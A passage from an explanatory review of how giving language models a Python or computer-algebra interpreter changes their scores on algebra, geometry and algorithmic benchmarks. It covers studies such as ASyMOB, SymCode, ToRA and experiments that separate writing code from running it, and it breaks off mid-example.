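Models tend to get variants of the same seed problem right or wrong together, so Shalyt and colleagues estimate that the benchmark's 35,368 problems are equivalent to about 1,440 independent questions. This makes each score uncertain by roughly 2.4 points either way. The differences for Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini are too small to support firm conclusions, but GPT-4o's gain and Gemini 2.5 Flash's loss are much too large for this uncertainty to explain.

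Python raised GPT-4o's score and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's in every topic. GPT-4o gained most on hypergeometric functions, where its score tripled from 16.3% to 49.6%, and least on differential equations. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost most on limits, falling from 92.2% to 79.4%. Limits were the easiest topic for the models on average, so Gemini was failing with Python on problems it could nearly always solve without it.

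The evidence that code helps weaker models is not as strong as a summary of the first version by the Ramanujan Machine project, the group behind the benchmark, suggests. The project reported boosts of over 30% for weaker models on some variants and marginal gains for the best ones.

The large gains came from GPT-4.1, whose score on symbolic variants rose from 18.4% to 51.5% with code. But its score on variants with random two-digit numbers fell from 53.7% to 30.0%, and it is hard to see why Python would help with letters and ten-digit numbers but hurt with two-digit ones. In the larger version, GPT-4.1's total is slightly lower with code. The evidence for a big gain among weaker models now comes mostly from GPT-4o.

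The interpreter also added about $1,050 to the bill for each OpenAI model, or 3 cents a question. This more than doubled the cost of running o4-mini, with no measurable benefit.

### Why code lowered some scores

Shalyt and colleagues offer two explanations for the losses. The prompt requires Python even for problems that don't suit it, and a naive call to SymPy often fails on a hard expression.

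SymPy on its own, without a language model, solved 39.2% of the variants. It also solved all 100 seeds, but that is an effect of how the seeds were selected. GPT-4o with code scored slightly below 39.2%, so handing problems to SymPy was a big improvement over working in text for that model. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini solved about twice as many problems in text as SymPy did alone. Models that good lose points when they hand whole problems to SymPy and accept whatever it returns. As a rough illustration, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have lost the 9 points it did lose if it had done this on a random 23% of the problems.

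SymPy's weaknesses are partly due to missing information. It does not simplify √(A²) to A unless the program declares that A is positive, because √(A²) equals −A when A is negative. A person reading the problem usually makes such assumptions without noticing. No such assumption is needed when A is replaced by a number, which may be why Shalyt and colleagues found several problems that computer algebra systems could solve as seeds but not with letters added. WolframAlpha, Wolfram's online calculation engine, gave a wrong answer for the version of the tangent limit with three letters.

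SymPy also struggles with disguised expressions. It could not reduce the hard trigonometric and hyperbolic expressions to 1, although the language models could when given each expression separately. The hyperbolic one is easy for anyone who recognises that log(u + √(u² + 1)) is arcsinh(u). The numerator then simplifies to Ax, which cancels with the denominator.

This suggests a division of labour in which the model simplifies the problem and the software computes the result. For example, to integrate x²eˣ multiplied by that hyperbolic expression, a model can first simplify the expression to 1 and send SymPy only x²eˣ, for which SymPy immediately returns (x² − 2x + 2)eˣ. Sending the whole product would give SymPy a much harder integral.

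Shalyt and colleagues give a real example with a harder integral. GPT-4o, working in text, considered a correct substitution but still reached a wrong answer. SymPy, Mathematica and WolframAlpha all failed when given the integral directly. The researchers then told GPT-4o to simplify the integral by substitution before writing code. It did, and Mathematica solved the simplified integral.

This is only one integral, and the instruction to simplify first came from people who knew where the difficulty was. The example shows that the combination can solve a problem that neither part solved alone, but it doesn't show how often a model would simplify first without being told.

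### Earlier tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2023 and 2024 the models were much weaker at algebra, and tools made a clearer difference. *MATHSENSEI* (Das, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) connected GPT-3.5 to several tools in a fixed sequence. One module wrote and ran Python, with instructions to use SymPy. Others queried WolframAlpha or searched the web. Each module added its output to the prompt for the next, and a final module wrote the solution. Das and colleagues removed modules and changed their order to estimate what each one contributed on the MATH test set.

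| Setup | Algebra | Intermediate algebra | All of MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 46.7 | 16.2 | 34.5 |
| Python with SymPy | 60.0 | 21.1 | 44.6 |
| WolframAlpha | 57.8 | 31.5 | 42.6 |
| Python, then WolframAlpha | 61.6 | 35.0 | 47.6 |

Python did well on ordinary algebra but added only 5 points on intermediate algebra, where WolframAlpha added 15. Das and colleagues read a sample of solutions and found that most of the Python failures in intermediate algebra came from code that crashed or could not represent the objects in the problem. WolframAlpha accepts looser queries, including ordinary English. A module that repaired crashed programs raised the intermediate algebra score with Python from 21.1% to 26.9%, which also suggests that the difficulty lay largely in expressing the problem in SymPy.

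Every tool setup also gave GPT-3.5 extra passes over the problem, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. Adding a web search after the Python step lowered the overall score from 44.6% to 39.0%.

In these experiments, forcing GPT-3.5 to use the Python module lowered its score on the grade-school problems of GSM8K from 77.0% to 74.1%. Das and colleagues examined 20 problems that the model got right in text and wrong with Python. In 18 of them, the program was wrong because the model wrote elaborate SymPy code for a problem that needed a few lines of arithmetic. Telling it not to use SymPy raised its Python score by two or three points.

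A stronger model without tools could also outscore a weaker one with them. GPT-4 scored 70.8% on the algebra problems using text alone, higher than GPT-3.5 scored with any combination of modules. On intermediate algebra, however, GPT-4 scored 23.4% using text alone, below the 35.0% that GPT-3.5 scored with Python and WolframAlpha.

Davis and Aaronson (2023), in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, tested GPT-4 on 105 original problems in mathematics and science and read every response. On 32 numerical problems that combined several calculations, GPT-4 scored 8.25 with WolframAlpha and 10 with Code Interpreter, OpenAI's Python tool. On 20 others, chosen because the answers were interesting, it scored 14.3 and 13.8. The remaining 53 needed no calculation, and GPT-4 did only moderately better than guessing on them. Davis and Aaronson were confident that the plug-ins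 helped, but they ran too few tests without them to measure the gain.

The study's value is in its descriptions of what went wrong when GPT-4 used its tools. WolframAlpha answered one question with an exact fraction whose numerator had 1,521 digits. GPT-4 couldn't estimate the fraction's size and didn't request a decimal. In another case, it sent WolframAlpha the formula F = ma, requested F, and received "a m". It also didn't use the tools in some cases where they would have helped. It made a mistake rearranging a formula that SymPy could have rearranged correctly, and it got a compound-interest problem wrong after working through it year by year in text without calling Python.

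A year later, Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, gave the same problems to o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. OpenAI had withdrawn the plug-ins by then. o1-preview solved 24 of the 32 numerical problems, 48 of the 53 calculation-free problems and 18 of the 20 interesting ones. The 24 seem to include two answers in which Davis describes errors, but 22 would still be more than double the best plug-in score. The problems had been online for a year, so o1-preview might have seen some in training, though Davis doubts this mattered much. Better reasoning raised scores on these problems more than WolframAlpha or Python had, as it also did among the ASyMOB models.

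### Writing the whole solution in SymPy

*SymCode* forces the model to answer only in code. Within the single SymPy script described earlier, the model has to explain each step in comments, declare what is known about every variable (for example, that x is a positive integer) and check its solutions against the original equations. An extended version, SymCode+, adds the repair loop, which usually allows at most two or three tries.

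GPT-5-nano, a small reasoning model from 2025, got the following scores. The text column gives the best of three prompting methods.

| Test set | Text | SymCode | SymCode+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 93.4 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 68.0 | 76.8 | 80.0 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 65.0 |

On the easiest set, where the model already answered more than 90% of problems correctly, forcing it to use code lowered its score by a couple of points. On the harder sets, code raised its score by 12 or 13 points. Within OlympiadBench, algebra scores rose the least of any subject because they were already high without code. Scores rose more on problems whose answer is an expression than on those whose answer is a number, as one would hope from a symbolic tool.

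SymPy itself seems to have mattered. The researchers removed parts of the method one after another and measured GPT-5-nano's AIME score each time. The score fell from 65.0% to 61.7% without the repair loop, then to 58.5% without the checks as well. When they also replaced SymPy with ordinary numerical Python, it fell to 48.3%, below the text score. That last drop is about six problems out of 60, so its size is uncertain, but it suggests that requiring this model to write a program did not help unless the program could do exact algebra.

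The types of error also changed. In the text solutions to AIME problems, 41.4% of the errors were arithmetic mistakes and 34.5% were faulty logic. With SymCode, 56.2% came from misreading the problem, which usually leaves no visible sign, and 31.3% came from using the library incorrectly, which can cause a visible crash.

Some of the text baselines look too low. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model set to its high reasoning level, scored 88.4% on MATH500 in text but only 11.6% on AIME. Such a steep drop is odd for a reasoning model, and a limit on output length or some other part of the test setup may have caused it. A length limit would give SymCode an advantage unrelated to SymPy, because its scripts were on average less than a quarter as long as ordinary step-by-step solutions. The OlympiadBench scores are also less precise than they appear. The paper describes a set of 674 problems, but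 every score is a multiple of 0.8%, which suggests a sample of 125.

### Newer models in 2026

The gain does not always vanish. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (Snopov and Magai, 2026) tested 15 newer systems on 133 research-level problems, with and without SageMath, a free computer algebra system that combines many specialised programs behind a Python interface. All 15 scored higher with SageMath, by an average of 9.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 rose from 67.7% to 75.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 66.2% to 73.7%. Qwen 3.7-Max gained the most, rising from 42.1% to 69.9%.

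The test differs from ASyMOB in ways that favour tool use. Its problems come from recent research papers, and Snopov and Magai used a language model to select ones that looked feasible to compute in SageMath. The models could make up to 15 calls per problem, read each result and change their approach, and they could look up SageMath's documentation. This setup removes much of the trouble with unfamiliar functions that held back GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It also makes it easier to simplify first and compute afterwards, because a model can try again after a failed call.

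Problem difficulty probably also matters. A model that can already solve nearly every limit in text has little to gain from software and can still lose points by misusing it. GPT-5.5 failed a third of the research problems in text, so it had more room to improve. The trained Qwen3-30B-Thinking in the previous section also had more room, and it gained 11.5 points on BeyondAIME when it could run Python.

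A weak text score did not guarantee a large gain, however. Grok 4.3 solved only about 39% of the problems in text and gained 3.8 points. Kimi 2.7 gained 1.5 points, or two problems, despite making 1,421 tool calls, the second most of any model. Snopov and Magai attribute both results to incorrect use of the tool.

The evidence for any single model is fairly weak. GPT-5.5's gain of 7.5 points is a net 10 problems. If it solved 10 new problems and missed none it had solved before, chance is a very unlikely explanation, but if it solved 25 new ones and missed 15 old ones, chance is quite plausible. The scores of all 15 systems moved in the same direction, which is more convincing, even though the systems were tested on the same problems.

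The bigger difficulty is that the models used far more tokens when they had SageMath. Qwen 3.7-Max used about 99 times as many per problem, and even the smallest increase, for Fugu-Ultra, a system that coordinates several models, was 4.5-fold. Without SageMath, Qwen wrote only around 2,400 tokens per problem, very little for research problems, so some of its 27.8 points may have come from thinking for longer. Across models, using more tokens did not reliably go with higher scores, since GPT-5.5 had the best score and the lowest token use of all the systems with SageMath. But comparing different models doesn't show what Qwen would have scored without SageMath if it had used a hundred times as many tokens.

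## Geometry scores with and without code

Before SymPy can help with a geometry problem, the model has to turn the problem into equations. Algebra problems are usually stated as equations or close to it, but in geometry this translation is a large part of the work, and a mistake in it carries through to the answer. In 2023, GPT-4 used programs to solve 59.1% of the algebra problems in MATH but only 38.0% of the geometry problems. There is little newer evidence on what an interpreter adds in geometry, and much of it concerns code that draws figures or software built only for geometry.

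### Turning a figure into equations

The usual method is to place the figure on coordinate axes, write each condition as a polynomial equation, and solve the equations. Suppose a triangle has sides AB = 13, BC = 14 and AC = 15, and the question asks for its circumradius, the radius of the circle through all three corners.

The axes can go anywhere, so it makes sense to put B at (0, 0) and C at (14, 0). Only A = (x, y) is then unknown, and the other two sides give

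x² + y² = 169 and (x − 14)² + y² = 225.

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 28x = 140, so x = 5 and y² = 144. Taking y = 12 puts A at (5, 12). The circumcentre is equidistant from B and C, so it is at (7, k) for some k. It is also equidistant from A and B, so 2² + (12 − k)² = 7² + k², which gives k = 33/8. The circumradius is the distance from (7, 33/8) to B, which is 65/8.

Someone who remembers that the circumradius is abc/4K, where a, b and c are the sides and K is the area, can skip most of the coordinate calculation. Heron's formula gives K = √(21 × 8 × 7 × 6) = 84, so the circumradius is 2,730/336, which is again 65/8. The formula is better for a model working in text because the calculation is shorter. The coordinate method requires only Pythagoras's theorem but has more steps, which an interpreter can do exactly. In SymPy's geometry module, the single expression `Triangle(sss=(13,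 14, 15)).circumradius` also returns 65/8.

### Choosing the right solution

The equation y² = 144 also has the solution y = −12. The point (5, −12) satisfies both original equations and gives the mirror image of the triangle. The choice doesn't matter here because both triangles have the same circumradius.

The choice of solution matters once the problem has another point. Suppose that BCD is an equilateral triangle outside ABC, and the question asks for the length of AD. D must be 14 away from both B and C, which gives two solutions, (7, 7√3) and (7, −7√3). The one outside ABC is (7, −7√3), so AD is √(295 + 168√3), or about 24.2. The other solution gives about 2.0. The program will print whichever one the model selects. To choose correctly, the model has to add the condition that A and D are on opposite sides of BC, which it can get from the word "outside" or from the figure.

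Such conditions are easy to leave out. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MechGeo*, point out that "D lies on BC" can mean that D is on the infinite line, on the segment, or strictly between B and C. Their system used a language model to translate 43 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. It proved 29 of the translated statements and found counterexamples to the other 14, which are figures that satisfy every written condition but not the conclusion. After experts corrected these 14 statements, the system proved them too.

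About a third of the translations were wrong, even though the system had checked and repaired them before attempting a proof. Shen and colleagues name missing conditions about position as a main difficulty, though these may not explain all 14 errors. A model that writes an ordinary Python script has no such checking and repair step.

Writing a geometric construction as code is itself hard. On *PyGeoX*, a set of construction tasks from *Internalizing Geometric Law* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.52 on the easy tasks and 0.25 on the hard ones.

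### When the equations become too large

Each new point can add two unknowns, and exact solvers work by eliminating unknowns one at a time. Eliminating an unknown from two quadratic equations can leave an equation of degree 4. With four quadratics in four unknowns, naive elimination produces equations of degree 4, then 16, then 256, although such a system normally has at most 16 solutions. Better methods, such as Gröbner bases, avoid much of this waste, but intermediate expressions can still become enormous even when the final answer is a small fraction. In practice, the program runs until it reaches its time or memory limit.

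Shen and colleagues note that the amount of computation depends heavily on the choice of coordinates and on the order in which the solver eliminates the unknowns. Placing B at the origin and C on an axis, as above, removes three unknowns before the solver starts. In their system, a language model plans a geometric proof, breaks it into smaller claims and converts only some of these, rather than the whole figure, to polynomials. SymPy or Singular, another computer algebra system, then tries to write the polynomial for the conclusion as a combination of those for the hypotheses.

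A small example is the theorem that the three perpendicular bisectors of a triangle meet at a point. If O is on the bisectors of AB and BC, then OB² − OA² = 0 and OC² − OB² = 0. Adding the two equations gives OC² − OA² = 0, so O is also on the bisector of AC. In a harder problem, each equation may have to be multiplied by a long polynomial before they are added. SymPy or Singular can find these polynomials, and Lean can check them using only multiplication and addition.

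When a problem asks only for a number, a program can also solve the equations numerically. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues used this method to draw diagrams in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025). Their program starts from rough positions and adjusts the coordinates until every condition holds. It found diagrams for 43 of 44 IMO problems within an hour. A script could measure a length or an angle on such a diagram and try to identify the exact value from its decimal.

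### Geometry and algebra in ToRA

The gap between subjects is clearest in results from 2023. Gou and colleagues broke down the MATH scores of their ToRA models, which alternate written reasoning with code, by subject. In the table, GPT-4 and the model in the third row wrote programs without written reasoning, and WizardMath works only in text.

| Model | Geometry | Precalculus | Algebra | All of MATH |
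|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, programs only | 38.0 | 29.3 | 59.1 | 51.8 |
| ToRA-Code-7B | 24.0 | 31.0 | 61.7 | 44.6 |
| ToRA-Code-7B, programs only | 15.4 | 14.7 | 52.4 | 36.8 |
| WizardMath-7B, text only | 6.5 | 6.0 | 16.3 | 11.2 |

ToRA-Code-7B slightly outscored GPT-4 on algebra but was 14 points behind on geometry. Measured in points, its lead over WizardMath suggests that code helps much less with geometry (17.5 points) than with algebra (45.4 points). In relative terms the two gains are about equal, since both ToRA-Code scores are a little under four times WizardMath's. The gains can't be credited to Python alone, because ToRA-Code also started from a different base model with extra training on code and learned from solutions that GPT-4 had written.

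The comparison between the two ToRA rows is cleaner, but it shows what written reasoning adds to programs, not what code adds, because both models could run code. Without written reasoning, the score fell by 8.6 points in geometry, 9.3 in algebra and 16.3 in precalculus, which includes trigonometry and vectors. As a share of the score with written reasoning, the loss was over a third in geometry and about 15% in algebra. This fits the idea that a geometry program needs more planning before the model can write it.

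Part of the drop may come from a difference in training. The full model had an extra training stage, which used its own successful attempts and corrected versions of its failed ones. Skipping only this stage lowered the geometry score by 6.3 points. If the programs-only model also skipped it, the lack of written reasoning accounts for only 2.3 of the 8.6 points lost in geometry, but 10.4 of the 16.3 lost in precalculus.

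Gou and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with all three formats on MATH as a whole. Alternating text and code scored 19.1 points higher than text alone and 9.8 points higher than programs alone. They don't split this comparison by subject, so it doesn't show how much tools help with geometry.

The models' programs suggest why geometry gained so little in absolute terms. In algebra, the models mostly called SymPy and its equation solvers. In geometry, they mainly used Python's tools for exact fractions, apparently more for arithmetic than for setting up and solving figures in coordinates. Gou and colleagues also examined 100 randomly selected attempts by hand and attributed 21% of the failures to misread diagrams. MATH supplies its diagrams as drawing code, so these models had to work out each picture from text.

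### Coordinates, constructions and vectors

More recent models seem to favour coordinates even when they can't run code. In *GeoGramBench*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 500 problems that come with drawing code in place of a picture. They read many of the failed solutions and found that models tended to calculate with coordinates even when a geometric construction would have been much shorter. The models rarely added an auxiliary line, which is a line not in the original figure that makes a useful relationship visible. Luo and colleagues based this on representative examples and didn't count how often it happened.

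If the preference is general, an interpreter should suit these models well, because it would do the calculations in a method they already use. It would help less with the other failures that Luo and colleagues describe, such as confusing clockwise with anticlockwise or attaching a label to the wrong point. Such mistakes lead a model to write the wrong equations or choose the wrong one of two solutions.

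Complex figures were hard for every model. GPT-5 scored 90% on figures with one or two basic shapes and 85% on figures that combine several, but only 39% on the most complex group, which includes many solid figures. None of the models had a code interpreter, so these scores show where models could improve but not whether running code would help.

Luo and colleagues also found that drawing code can reveal the answer. In many MATH-500 problems, the code contains the radius or length that the problem asks for. They rescaled or hid such numbers in their own set. A model with Python could also calculate an angle or area from the coordinates in the drawing code, without using any of the geometry in the question. Some of the benefit of running code on MATH's geometry problems could come from this shortcut, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

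A model's success on a geometry problem can depend on the form in which the problem is written. In *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry*, Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models without tools on 158 school problems, each written in three equivalent forms: Euclidean (in words, with lengths and angles), coordinate and vector. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 58% of the problems in Euclidean form and 45% in vector form. It failed 15 problems only in vector form and 2 only in Euclidean form. The pattern was much weaker for GPT-5.2, which failed 4 only in vector form and 2 only in Euclidean form.

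Jawandhia and colleagues give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12. In Euclidean form, the area is half of 5 × 12, or 30. In vector form, the model has to find two side vectors, take their cross product and halve its length, which requires nine subtractions, six multiplications, three squares and a square root. Models often stated the right vector formula and then got a sign wrong. Python has a function for the cross product, so an interpreter ought to prevent many of these errors, although the researchers did not test this.

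They did test a change of prompt, having Gemini 2.5 Flash first rewrite each problem in Euclidean form and then solve it. Its vector score rose from 45% to 97%, which they take as evidence that the model could solve the problems but struggled with the vector form. That can't be the whole explanation, because its score on problems already in Euclidean form also rose, from 58% to 95%. The two-stage procedure must have helped in some other way, perhaps by giving the model an extra pass over each problem. The original scores are also suspiciously low for school geometry. The strict answer format may have contributed, since responses that broke its rules were marked wrong.

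### Problems with diagrams

Many geometry problems give some of the information needed for the equations only in the figure. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geometry Problem Solving in the Large Model Era*, divide the task into parsing, which extracts the facts from the text and the figure, and reasoning, which derives the answer from them. An interpreter mostly helps with reasoning. If the model misreads a side length of 8 as 3, Python will still calculate exactly, but with the wrong length.

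Writing programs can help only slightly when the model doesn't get good information about the picture. *A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) lists an early example from MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. GPT-4, working from captions and from text that other software had extracted from the images, scored 30.5% when it reasoned in text and 31.7% when it wrote programs.

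Sharma, Dalmia and colleagues (2024), in *GeoCoder*, found a much larger difference with a model that took the figures as input. They trained LLaVA 1.5, which has 7 billion parameters, either to reason in words or to write Python. Their main test was GeomVerse, a set of computer-generated problems where some lengths and angles appear only in the image. Depth 1 problems involve a single shape, and deeper ones chain several shapes. They also used GeoQA-NO, a set of Chinese middle-school exam problems with the answer options removed. An answer within 3% of the correct value counted as right.

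| Training | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | GeoQA-NO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 82.0 | 64.0 | 42.0 | 28.0 |
| Python | 95.0 | 77.5 | 60.1 | 42.3 |

These gains of 13 to 18 points come from more than exact arithmetic. The Python model could call a library of 47 geometry functions, which supplied formulas as well as calculations. One function, for example, finds the third side of a triangle from two sides and the angle between them. The model also wrote four programs for each problem and used the first one that ran, which gave it a way to recover from crashes that the text model did not have or need.

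Arithmetic was not the main remaining obstacle. If each shape in a chain were as easy as a single shape, a model with 95% accuracy at depth 1 would get about 86% at depth 3, but the Python model got 60%. Of its 1,000 programs at that depth, 34 crashed and 365 ran normally but gave a wrong answer. Sharma and colleagues don't separate misread figures from wrong formulas, but they say that models like theirs struggle with geometric figures because their vision components learned mostly from photographs.

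Code can also help a model examine a figure, for example by enlarging part of it. In *CodeDance*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to use Python to crop, enlarge and mark images as well as to calculate. The original model scored 25.0 on MathVision, a set of competition problems with figures. Training on worked examples with code lowered the score to 23.0, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 29.6. The total gain of 4.6 points can't be divided between the tool and the training, because Song and colleagues didn't compare the result with a text-only version that had the same training. The fall to 23.0 shows that access to code and practice in using it weren't enough by themselves to raise the score. On a test of counting objects in photographs, the same two stages of training raised the score from 50.4 to 77.1, a much larger gain than on any of their mathematics tests.

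Another approach, described in *Concise Geometric Description as a Bridge* (2026), is to give a language model a short text description of the figure. The method performed about as well as leading closed models that process the image directly, and on one test it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9 points. This suggests that language models can solve many diagram problems once they have an accurate description.

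### Dedicated geometry engines

AlphaGeometry2, a Google DeepMind system from early 2025, uses software that does only geometry. Its deduction engine starts from the facts in the problem and applies a fixed set of rules, such as those for similar triangles and points on a common circle, until it can derive nothing new. If it hasn't reached the conclusion, a language model suggests points to add to the diagram and the engine runs again. The language model learned to do this from about 300 million computer-generated theorems.

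The engine alone solved 16 of 50 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and the full system solved 42. Auxiliary points therefore account for most of the gain, and Luo and colleagues found that general models tend not to add them. Finding these points took a lot of search. With only the language model's single most likely suggestion, the system solved 2 of the 26 problems that needed them.

A general interpreter has no built-in geometric rules. The language model must supply the method, the coordinates and the conditions, and SymPy solves whatever equations it receives. AlphaGeometry2 proofs can explicitly state some facts about position, such as that two triples of points turn in the same direction or that two points are distinct, and the system checks these facts against a numerical diagram. *Draw2Think* (2026) describes a different kind of engine that keeps an exact representation of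 the figure, so a language model can query an angle directly. In Python, the language model would have to write code to extract the coordinates, form a dot product and take an inverse cosine.

This specialisation narrows the range of problems the system can handle. AlphaGeometry2's language can express 88% of the IMO geometry problems from those years, but not inequalities, solid geometry or figures with an arbitrary number of points. A person or model also has to translate each problem into that language. Gemini did so correctly for 33 of the 44 expressible problems. Python has no comparable limit on subject matter, so a model can use it for solid geometry as easily as for plane geometry.

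Algebraic methods can help a deduction engine solve more problems. In results listed by Chervonyi and colleagues, the first AlphaGeometry's engine solved 14 of 30 IMO problems alone and 21 when combined with Wu's method, which proves theorems by manipulating polynomials. More recently, Shen and colleagues combined language models, Lean and computer algebra to produce computer-checked proofs for 44 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2026, although experts had to correct some of the formal statements first.

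### Paired scores from 2026

Few published comparisons from 2026 test the same model on the same geometry problems with and without a general Python interpreter. Two results nearly fit this description, but in one the code doesn't calculate the answer, and in the other the tool isn't Python.

In *GeoMathCode*, Zhang, Dai and Freitas (2026) tested models on 1,000 problems, mainly geometry but also some algebra, calculus and statistics. At each step of a solution, the model wrote Python to draw the figure. After training on such solutions, Qwen3.5-9B answered 55% of the problems correctly with the code and 54% without it. Two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model showed equally small differences. The trained Qwen3.5-9B model's code worked 97% of the time, so faulty programs don't explain why the drawings had almost no influence on the answers. This is good evidence that writing code to illustrate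 a solution doesn't improve it, but it provides little evidence on whether code that solves the equations would help.

The other comparison, in *Dense Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in a Unified Geometry State* (2026), shows a large gain. The paper introduces OMNI-GEO, in which a language model translates the problem for a geometry engine and suggests steps during the search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 70.5% across three test sets by itself and 90.8% as part of this system. The gain was 22.6 points on plane geometry, 28.1 on solid geometry and 10.3 on problems about conics such as ellipses and parabolas. Grading was also stricter for OMNI-GEO, whose answers counted only if the engine had completed the derivation.

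The conics set is the only one of the three that is entirely in text, and its problems are already close to algebra. The smaller gain there may mean that the engine helps most when a model has to keep track of a figure, but Claude may also have had less room to improve on those problems. The 20-point average doesn't measure the effect of Python alone, because OMNI-GEO also has its own geometric rules and a search procedure, and the plain model had neither.

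With *SymCode*, GPT-5-nano's scores on OlympiadBench rose least in algebra, where they were already high. This is the best hint about how a general interpreter affects geometry scores. Geometry may gain more than algebra when a capable model writes the equations itself and the problem is fully stated in words. ToRA's 2023 scores showed the opposite pattern, and its models seldom used SymPy for geometry.

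## Experiments that remove or corrupt the execution of code

A model with an interpreter writes part of its solution as a program instead of in words, and Python carries out that part instead of the model. Either change could raise the score, because writing a program might improve the model's plan and running it removes slips in the calculation. The paired comparisons in algebra and geometry measure both effects together. Separating them requires an experiment that changes what happens to the code after the model has written it.

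### Writing code without running it

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, compared three ways of answering the same question:

- Text: the model reasons in words, without any code, and gives an answer.
- Simulated code: the model writes a Python program, works through it in words and gives the answer it expects the program to return.
- Executed code: Python runs that same program, and its output is the answer.

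The model writes the solution differently in text and in simulated code, but does all the computation itself in both. Executed code uses the same program as simulated code, but an interpreter runs it instead of the model.

The test consisted of 40 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic, sorting, finding shortest paths and planning the shortest round trip through several cities. Six models attempted each of the 1,113 problems three times in each condition. They were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Codestral and Mixtral, all small or dated by late 2026. The table gives the percentage of correct answers overall and for the three largest groups of problems.

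| Problems | Text | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,113 | 17.21 | 17.37 | 48.84 |
| Arithmetic (180) | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
| Tasks whose running time grows with the square of the input (297) | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
| NP-hard tasks, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast (360) | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |

Writing code without running it made almost no difference. Scores were 0.15 points higher with simulated code than with text (95% interval −0.30 to +0.61). Running the code added 31.47 points (interval 29.20 to 33.71). All six models showed this pattern.

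In 33.08% of the attempts, the executed program gave the right answer but the simulation did not. The reverse happened in only 1.61%. Both were therefore right in about 15.8% of attempts, so the models correctly simulated only about a third of the programs that worked. When the program was wrong, the simulation still gave the right answer about 3% of the time.

Doing the same steps more accurately explains only part of the 31-point gap. The programs could use several scientific libraries, including PuLP, which solves optimisation problems. If a program calls PuLP to solve a problem in one line, the model has no steps to simulate, and the library supplies the algorithm as well as the arithmetic. The NP-hard tasks, where this is most likely, account for more than half of the overall gap. Arithmetic is a cleaner test because libraries add little there, and execution still raised the score by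 39 points.

All three methods scored zero on ten of the tasks, including a group on scheduling, sorting and outlining sets of points. Python can sort a list with a single call, so these zeros suggest a problem with the test itself, possibly the required answer format. The ten tasks contain only a tenth of the problems and can't have created the gap, but they make the models look somewhat weaker than they were.

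### Could better plans have gone unnoticed?

The tiny difference between text and simulated code is the most direct evidence so far on whether writing a program helps a model plan. It counts against a large benefit, but the test isn't very sensitive, because a better plan produces a right answer only if the model simulates it correctly. For example, if writing code raised the share of correct plans by 1.5 points and the models simulated a third of the extra plans correctly, their score would rise by only half a point, which is within the interval. An even larger improvement could go unnoticed if the extra plans were for harder problems, where simulation nearly always fails.

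Tong and colleagues tried to compare the plans more directly. They had a model translate each program into prose, then answer the question with that prose added. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.0% with the question alone, 52.0% with the translated program and 56.5% with its own original text reasoning. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of reasoning across the models tested and concluded that code carries the same useful information as text. But when they repeated the test on Haiku with different numbers of worked examples in the translation prompt, it always scored lower with the translated programs than with its text reasoning, by 4.5 to 13.3 points. This weakens the evidence for their conclusion, since either the programs left out something useful or the translation lost it.

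They also prove, in a simplified linear model, that code is never a worse representation than text. But the proof assumes that a text solution contains the same relevant information as the code, plus irrelevant variation in wording, and that is much of what the experiment was meant to test.

Stronger models gained less. On a subset of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in text, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with executed code. The executed-code score excludes 26 attempts, probably because the grading script couldn't read their output, and falls to 50.0% if they count as wrong. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are too incomplete to use. The model scored 52.7% in text, 73.4% with simulated code and 77.5% with executed code, but the two code scores cover only 158 and 138 problems. Counting every missing attempt as wrong would put the text score well above both code scores.

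The tasks also have little in common with competition algebra. Most require a standard algorithm that the model can recall, and the libraries did not include SymPy. On ASyMOB's symbolic problems, the strongest models did no better with code than without it, so there is no reason to expect a 31-point gain from execution on those problems.

### Taking the interpreter away after a success

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, took the interpreter away from models that had just used it successfully. OOD means "out-of-distribution", or unlike the training data. They built a task with randomly generated problems that, unlike most competition problems, have no evident shortcut.

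The model has to find a hidden rule that turns a row of bits into a single output bit. The rule is a list of terms, each with its own switch bit and three bits from a shared set of 12. A term equals 1 if all four of its bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1, and 0 otherwise. This is addition over GF(2), the number system with only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0.

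The model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows with their outputs, and must name the three shared bits in the next term. In all 32 rows, the switch for the next term is on and the switches for later terms are off.

To illustrate the method with a smaller version, suppose there are four shared bits, each term uses two, and the one known term uses bits 1 and 2.

1. In one row, the known term's switch is on, the shared bits are 1101 and the output is 0. The known term equals 1, so the next term must also equal 1 to make the total even. Its two bits are therefore among bits 1, 2 and 4.
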